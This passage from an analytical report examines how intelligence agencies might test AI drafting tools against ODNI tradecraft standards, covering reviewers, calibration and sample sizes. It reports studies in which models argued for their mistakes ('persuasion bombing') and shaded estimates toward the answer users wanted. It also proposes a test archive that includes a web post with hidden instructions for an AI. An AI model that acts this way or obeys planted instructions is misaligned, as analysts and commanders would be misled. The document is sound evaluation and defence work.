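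This simple model assumes one error per draft, and real reviewers don't calculate this precisely. But it supports spending money on making claims easier to check, because a smaller κ lowers the threshold. It also shows that how much to check should depend on the stakes. If a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.08 percent.

### Adding a second reviewer or a second model

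If a second reviewer also catches 70 percent of fabrications, and her misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, fewer than four of the 12 remaining fabrications should get through.

But suppose ten of the 40 fabrications cite reports that neither reviewer has permission to open, and both let such claims pass. Each reviewer catches 28 of the other 30, which is still 70 percent overall. After the first review, 12 fabrications remain. The second reviewer can catch only two of them, so about ten reach readers. The second review doubles the agency's reviewing costs but removes about two fabrications instead of eight. Giving one reviewer wider access would help more than adding a second reviewer with the same restrictions.

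Checking the output with a second model has similar limits. In the test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors planted in legal documents. But its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0 percent, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false. With errors as rare as 2 percent, an even larger share of warnings could be false, and reviewers might start to ignore the warnings. All the models struggled with subtle errors, which people are also likely to miss.

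AI reviewers can also rely too much on a drafting model. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs with nine figures each. When Lijo told it the drafting model's true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

Asking the original model to defend its work may be worse than useless. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes. The model responded with what the researchers called "persuasion bombing" instead of correcting itself.

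A second reader is most valuable when it notices different things from the first. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared reviews of 72 graduate student projects by people and by versions of Claude. The models often caught technical mistakes and invalid methods that people had overlooked, while people were better at interpreting the statistics and judging whether the argument made sense. The problems they found barely overlapped, so in this case adding a model to human review helped more than adding another person with the same habits would have.

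### What has helped

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, found that a short, structured course made analysts better at telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. The course taught them to look for visible flaws, but a false sentence about a military unit may have none. People might learn more from being fooled than from a course. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. But people who check more also find more fabrications, so the survey doesn't show which came first.

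**Links to exact passages** should help because they cut the time it takes to check each claim. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. Otherwise, explanations can make people trust the machine more. The skin specialists' mistakes show that the reader has to check whether the linked passage supports the particular claim, not just whether it is related. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes that software also mark unsupported claims and possible omissions, which would give reviewers a reason to look for what is missing.

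The evidence that **displaying uncertainty** helps reviewers catch errors is weaker. The cadets responded sensibly to a label about how well tested the adviser was, but that label described the whole system. An analyst needs to know which of 20 claims to doubt, and the model won't flag a fabrication it states confidently.

Forming a view before seeing the model's answer reduces over-reliance in some experiments, according to *Trusting the Tool*. It isn't complete protection, since the skin specialists had all answered before they saw the model's advice. The order may also matter less than its supporters hope. In a 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium*, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Forming a view first also suits some tasks better than others. The analyst can write down whether she expects unit X to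 move before she reads the model's judgment, but she can't form a view on what 50 unread reports contain.

### People also make mistakes without a model

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that unaided analysts miss things too. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, researchers assigned law students to do six legal tasks with a retrieval tool, a reasoning model without retrieval, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) adds that the 127 students' work had roughly the same rate of hallucinations with the retrieval tool as without AI. Nobody has published how many false claims intelligence analysts would write without AI, so we can't tell whether reviewers who let through 12 fabrications a day do worse than the same analysts would unaided.

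The skin specialists' overall accuracy also rose, from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, after they saw the model's answers. Chanda and colleagues counted 110 answers that the doctors changed from wrong to right and 23 that they changed from right to wrong. That result is good for most purposes, but a similar one would be bad in intelligence if the correct answers lost were the most important ones, such as a judgment that unit X is staying where it is.

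An agency could avoid some of that risk by having the analyst write the assessment and the model criticise it. The model might point out a report she overlooked or a date she copied wrongly, and each objection would be short enough to check. She would lose the time an automatic draft saves, and she could still abandon a correct judgment because of a confidently worded objection.

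## How should a tool be tested before analysts rely on it?

An agency can test whether its analysts do better when they use the model to write drafts or to criticise them. It needs a way to mark the analysts' answers, and enough questions and answers to rule out luck. American agencies already mark finished reports against written rules, which a test can reuse, although most of these rules describe good analysis in terms that nobody can count.

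### What the rules require

After a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress told the intelligence agencies to adopt standards for sound analysis. ODNI first issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The revised version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards. An analyst should describe how good her sources are, express uncertainty properly, distinguish facts from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. She should also make the work relevant to its reader, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgments, be accurate, and use charts or maps where they help. Each agency must regularly grade its own reports against these standards.

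ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source, with an identifier that leads to one particular document. The endnote should point to the most original source that has the information in usable form. So if a tool supports a claim about unit X by citing a colleague's paper that only repeats an intercept, the citation falls short even if the claim is true. If a source might disappear, such as a web post or a chat transcript, the agency must normally keep a record of it for at least a year. In a crisis, an analyst may send out a report without full sourcing but must reissue it with the sources within 30 days.

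ODNI did not write either directive for language models. Federal News Network reports that a newer ODNI standard, from December 2024, covers how to cite AI-generated material in open-source work. But an analyst can cite a tool correctly without knowing how often it is wrong.

### Turning the rules into measurements

| What the directives require | What to count | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| An endnote that identifies one document | Citations that lead to a real document | Software |
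| A source that bears on the claim | Claims that the cited passage fully supports | Software, with people checking a sample |
| The most original source | Citations to the original rather than to a later paper | Software and people |
| A description of source quality | Warnings about sources that survive into the summary | People |
| All available information | Important facts, listed in advance, that the summary includes | People |
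| Facts kept apart from judgments | Sentences that present a judgment as a fact | Trained graders |
| Alternatives | Plausible explanations, listed in advance, that the tool considers | Trained graders |

Testers should first check that sources exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses cited by leading commercial models and the research agents built on them are invented. In an earlier benchmark, between 78 and 94 percent of citations supported their claims, but the benchmark assumed that every address worked. If 10 percent of a tool's citations lead nowhere and 90 percent of the rest support their claims, only 81 percent of all its citations are sound.

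Tests should also count the reports a tool fails to finish, because a tool that finished only the easy ones would otherwise look more accurate than it is. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models and found that the leading ones produced a cited report in 83 to 100 percent of tasks, while the open-source ones did so in 17 to 40 percent.

Some newer tools divide a question among several agents, so that one might search, another take notes and a third write. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes checking each agent's output for invented content and lost citations by comparing it only with what that agent received. If the note-taking agent drops the report number of the fuel intercept, the agency can then tell which step to repair.

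It is harder to test whether a tool keeps facts apart from judgments. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) turns this standard into testable criteria. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, imagines a surveillance team's report on a suspected spy who drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A summary that says only that he drove "evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation. The tool should report what he did, then say that this may indicate an attempt to avoid surveillance, and cite a source for that interpretation.

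McMahon then adds a second report establishing that the suspect wasn't the driver. A good tool should drop the interpretation. A tester could do the same for unit X by adding a report that the flatcars beside the depot belong to a mining company, then checking whether the tool revises its judgment.

Test results are scarce. In a question published by Air University, Air Force officers asked how to verify a model's sourcing, objectivity and political independence, but they offered no answer. The closest to an answer is a study by John Borek and Seth Marcotte, summarised in the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026). They used ODNI's rating scale to compare Gemini and Copilot with human analysts. The models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgments. They scored best on considering alternatives,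 relevance and clear argument.

That pattern should worry an agency, because the weak areas are the ones readers use to judge how far to trust a report. The University of Virginia's *Testing Time* found a similar pattern when researchers gave 13 models data that changed over time. The models had trouble expressing uncertainty and documenting how they reached their conclusions, and their judgments often became less reliable when they had longer to reason.

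### Do graders agree with each other?

Graders who give high marks for clear argument may partly be rewarding good prose. IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, once asked researchers how their methods separated the quality of reasoning from the quality of writing, and how closely graders agreed. The distinction matters even more for language models, which write fluently whether or not their reasoning is sound.

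In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) tested how closely raters agreed by giving 41 postgraduate students a simplified version of ODNI's scale and 27 reports on invented reasoning problems to rate. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the students scored 0.29 when all the criteria counted equally and zero when evidence and reasoning counted for more than communication.

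A second group of students first spent 45 minutes marking a practice report together. Their agreement rose to 0.61 with equal weights and 0.49 with the other weights. The true benefit may be smaller, because Marcoci and colleagues had picked the reports that caused the most disagreement the first time, so some improvement was likely anyway. With only ten reports, the margin of error was also very large. Still, the practice took only 45 minutes, so an agency has little reason to skip it. The agency should also publish each standard's score separately, because a single total depends so much on the weights.

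Software can do some of the marking, if testers choose it carefully. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) warns against the common measures that compare a model's wording with a reference text. Intelligence reports share so much vocabulary that these measures gave unusually high scores, even across different data sets. Small programs that check whether a passage supports a claim do much better, and according to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), they match large models at a fraction of the cost. For drafted reports, *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) combines criteria from human experts with tests of whether a model extracts the right technical details.

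### Does "likely" mean likely?

Directive 203 gives each expression of probability a range.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A tool is calibrated if events happen about as often as its terms imply. Suppose it calls a move "very likely" in 20 cases and the unit moves in 13 of them, or 65 percent. The tool looks overconfident, but 20 cases are too few to be sure. A tool whose "very likely" events happen 80 percent of the time would still get 13 or fewer right out of 20 about 9 percent of the time by chance. It would very rarely get 65 or fewer right out of 100.

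Calibration alone isn't enough, because a useless tool can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a general is watching 25 units, and six of them move. A tool that gives every unit a 24 percent chance of moving is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the general decide which units to watch. A second tool gives five units an 80 percent chance, and four of them move. It gives the other 20 a 10 percent chance, and two of them move. The second tool is also perfectly calibrated, but it is far more useful.

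The Brier score shows the difference. For each case, the tester squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the unit moved, 0 if it didn't), then averages the squares across all cases. A lower score is better. The first tool scores 0.18 and the second 0.10.

Software can check a simpler rule. Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because confidence describes the evidence and probability describes the event. The sentence "We have high confidence that unit X is likely to move" breaks this rule.

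### Does the conclusion change with the wording?

A tool could pass all of these tests and still lean towards whatever answer the user seems to want. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) had 14 models analyse invented data, so the researchers knew the correct answer.

The data covered prices at 50 hospitals over five years. Eighteen of the hospitals went through a merger, which gradually raised prices by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and had no effect in the other three. By the end, the average rise across all departments was 4.17 percent. Allen and Peterson added seasonal swings, random shocks and missing records, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. A competent analysis that averaged over the whole period would find a rise of about 2 percent.

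Each model received the same data with one of three requests. The neutral request asked it to determine whether hospitals raised prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show that", followed by the claim that hospitals did raise prices or the claim that they did not. Most models answered each request 30 times, but the four Gemini models answered 15 times because they cost more. The researchers then relabelled the hospitals as shops and repeated the test, for a total of 2,160 responses.

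They measured accuracy by how close a model's estimates were to the true effects when it was asked neutrally. They measured stability by how much those estimates shrank when the user wanted to find no effect. For example, an estimate that fell from a 2 percent rise to a 0.5 percent rise would have shrunk by 75 percent.

The most accurate models were often the least stable. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted no effect, and the better models generally gave higher estimates when asked to show a rise. Pressure also affected the choice of method. Few models detected that the price rises built up gradually. Those that did were mostly leading models asked to show a rise, and detecting the gradual build-up made the effect look larger.

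Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful model could respond to "I want to show" by presenting its findings sympathetically or suggesting other analyses, without changing the estimate. This answers the objection that the phrase is an instruction and the models were only following it. Allen and Peterson are right about analysis, because an officer who asks a tool to show that unit X is staying put still needs to know if the unit is moving.

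The trade-off is less certain. It rests on 14 models from four companies, and all four companies have since released newer ones. The shop data used the same numbers under different labels, so it tested whether the subject mattered and did not add a second problem. The researchers limit their claim to formal data analysis, and the results may differ when a model weighs a human source against a satellite image. Even so, it is not safe to assume that a more capable model will be steadier.

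An agency can use almost the same test. It gives the tool a set of documents and asks whether unit X is preparing to move. Using the same documents, it then asks for an argument that the unit is preparing to move, and for an argument that it isn't. It repeats each request many times. The arguments may differ, but the tool's stated probability that the unit is preparing to move shouldn't change by more than chance would explain.

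Analysts should take the same test, because people also give in to pressure. Marcoci and colleagues describe an American official who had met Curveball, the source behind the false claims about Iraqi weapons laboratories, and who raised doubts about him before the 2003 invasion. A CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless", though he invited a sentence or two of warning.

### How many claims are enough?

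Suppose testers check 300 independent claims and find no fabrications. If the true fabrication rate were 1 percent, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower ones. Statisticians approximate this upper limit with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials when none has failed. At a rate of 1 percent, about 18 percent of 20-claim summaries would still contain at least one fabrication. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would require checking 3,000 claims and finding no fabrications.

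Comparing two versions takes more work. Suppose one has an error rate of 4 percent and the other 2 percent. The testers want an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and no more than a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. The number of claims needed from each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent requirement, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent requirement. With error rates of 0.04 and 0.02, the formula gives about 1,140 claims per version. A test with 200 claims per version would miss the difference nearly four times in five, and the supplier could then truthfully report finding no significant difference.

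Even 1,140 claims are too few if some share a document, because one misread report can make several claims wrong. The usual correction multiplies the required number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of claims per summary and r measures how strongly errors cluster, from 0 to 1. With 20 claims per summary and a modest r of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each version needs about 2,220 claims, or 111 summaries. If r is 0.2, each version needs nearly 5,500 claims.

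Checking 2,220 claims from each of two versions would take 296 hours at four minutes per claim. Four people could do that in about two weeks, and their labor would cost very little compared with what agencies spend on the tools.

### Which mistakes matter most?

A misspelt village name and an invented attack order count equally in an error rate. Testers can correct for this by weighting each mistake by its seriousness. For example, a minor slip could count 1 point, a mistake that would mislead an analyst 10, and one that could change a commander's decision 100. Two tools that each make 20 errors in 1,000 claims could then score anywhere from 20 to 2,000 points, depending on which mistakes they make.

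| | Minor | Misleading | Could change a decision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 5 | 15 | 0 | 155 |
| Tool B | 18 | 0 | 2 | 218 |

Both tools have an error rate of 2 percent, but Tool A is better on these weights. If the worst mistakes counted 50 points instead of 100, Tool B would be better, with a score of 118. The people who will act on the intelligence should therefore set the weights before anyone sees the results, and the agency should also publish the raw counts.

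The worst mistakes are the hardest to measure because they are rare. Finding two such mistakes in 1,000 passages is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.7 percent. Testers can learn more by choosing passages where a small error would be disastrous, such as an intercept whose meaning depends on the word "not".

### A fair comparison

To find out what an internal tool adds, testers should give the same tasks to the public version, the internal tool and an analyst without AI. Only the internal tool may receive secret documents, though, so better results on tasks that use them would show only that the documents were useful.

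Agencies should test a tool on an invented archive. Retired analysts could write several hundred reports about an imaginary country, including intercepts, accounts from human sources and news stories. No model could have seen them in training, and the writers would know what was true. The test should include a report that the agency later withdrew, questions that the documents can't answer, and a web post with hidden instructions for an AI system. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested AI agents for open-source intelligence only in non-adversarial conditions.

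Both tools should answer the questions twice, first with the same documents supplied directly and then with their own search programs. Any difference in the first round comes from the models and their instructions. If a difference appears only in the second round, the search programs are probably responsible. The archive must not change between rounds. A separate trial on real secret files can then compare the internal tool with analysts who have the same access.

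This still doesn't show what happens when people use the tools. In the next stage, analysts work on the archive with no model, with the public version and with the internal tool. Each analyst takes different questions under each condition, in a random order and with the same time limit. Thirty analysts who each wrote two summaries per condition would produce about 1,200 claims per condition, barely enough to tell a 4 percent error rate from a 2 percent one even if errors didn't cluster. Graders shouldn't know who or what wrote a summary, so somebody should put all the summaries in the same format first. The graders should record errors, important facts left out and the time taken.

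The tool that performs best by itself might not perform best with an analyst, because analysts may check its output less. The agency should base its choice on the second stage, when analysts use the tool, since that is how its staff will work.

People who neither built nor bought the tool should test it. One precedent is REASON, an IARPA programme for software that points out missing evidence and weak reasoning in an analyst's draft. IARPA planned for an independent team to test whether the software helped analysts write better reports. Outsiders were also involved in the Pentagon's tests of Claude, but the scores remain unpublished.

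### What if nobody knows the right answer?

The most serious objection is that answers to real intelligence questions often can't be checked. Marcoci and colleagues report that Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's approach to analysis, thought it almost impossible to say how accurate the estimates were. If an analyst says unit X is "likely" to move and it stays where it is, she may still have been right, because likely things sometimes don't happen. Her warning may also have led the general to reinforce the border, which made the other side call off the move.

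Measuring calibration solves part of this problem, because a hundred forecasts can reveal errors in a tool's probabilities that a single forecast can't. Several of the other measurements don't require knowing the outcome. On the day the tool writes a sentence, a tester can check whether the report it cites exists and supports the claim.

Past cases are easy to score because their outcomes are known, but those outcomes may also be in the model's training data. A model trained in 2026 has been trained on accounts of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so a correct "forecast" from the reporting of January 2022 is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Live forecasts avoid this problem. The agency seals the tool's probability estimate now and has someone score it in six months, though the agency may have replaced the model by then.

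Testing a tool on invented problems gives quick answers, but these problems are tidier than real ones. The descriptions of the problems Marcoci's team used contained everything needed to solve them. Real files have gaps, and much of an analyst's skill is in noticing them.

Following the tradecraft standards may not lead to accurate judgments. Marcoci and colleagues quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who say the intelligence community has placed "a massive institutional bet" that it does. Marcoci's team did not test that assumption, and good marks on ODNI's scale can't show whether it is true, because a tool could cite every source correctly, discuss three alternatives and still be wrong about the brigade. An agency that relies on a tool for judgments should also score the tool's forecasts for accuracy.

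### What to publish, and when to test again

An agency can publish most of this without helping an enemy. The test's design and date, the number of claims, the error rates by severity, and the model's name and version reveal nothing about a source. The agency could also publish the invented archive, but it should keep a second one secret so that suppliers can't train their models on the questions. Results by language or subject belong in a classified annex, because a hostile service could use them to learn which dialect the tool handles poorly. Congress should see both the public results and the annex. ODNI already prepares findings for it from reviews of ordinary reports.

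ODNI's citation standard of December 2024 is an encouraging example. It replaced a 2017 document that was not public, and a former official quoted by Federal News Network welcomed the change because companies and universities can now use the standard. But ODNI's rating scale did not appear to be public when *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) questioned its reliability.

A tool that has passed should be tested again when the system changes. A new model needs the full test, and the two weeks of checking would fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models, provided the archive and the graders were ready. Adding a new search program or a large collection of documents calls for repeating the citation and omission tests. For a small change to the standing instructions, a few hundred saved questions may be enough, though the rule of three limits what an error-free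 result can show.

Some problems will appear only in use. Writing in the CIA's journal, Pfaff recommends reviewing cases in which a model's judgment led to a mistake. Each case can become a question in the next test. This works only if the agency has kept the prompt, the documents and the answer. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that the standards should require traceable prompts and the reasons for choosing a model.

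### Why translation may pass and warning should not

Agencies should approve tools for particular tasks. Translation is a good candidate, and Pfaff lists it among the jobs that suit AI. Testers can measure even rare errors by running the tool on thousands of sentences that linguists have already translated. Anyone who knows both languages can spot most mistakes by checking the original, which remains on file. Approval should cover only the languages and dialects tested, and a linguist should still check any sentence on which a judgment depends.

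Warning of attack has none of these advantages. Suppose a tool watches 100 brigades for 50 weeks and makes 5,000 weekly judgments, ten of which come just before an attack. It catches nine of those ten and raises a false alarm on only 5 percent of the other 4,990, or about 250 times. Despite this accuracy, only about one alarm in 29 is real, and the general would probably stop reading them after a few months.

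The agency also couldn't be sure that the tool would detect nine out of ten attacks in future. With so few attacks to test it on, the true detection rate could be as low as 55 percent. Collecting enough real attacks to narrow that range would take decades, and by then both the model and the armies would have changed. Invented attacks can expose a bad tool, but they can't show that a good one will recognise the next real attack, especially if the enemy tries to disguise it as an exercise.

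The same tool could still find every report that bears on unit X, translate them, and list the evidence for and against a move, all of which testers can check. The analyst would then write the probability herself. Palmieri and colleagues recommend a similar division for open-source intelligence, with models helping to collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting.
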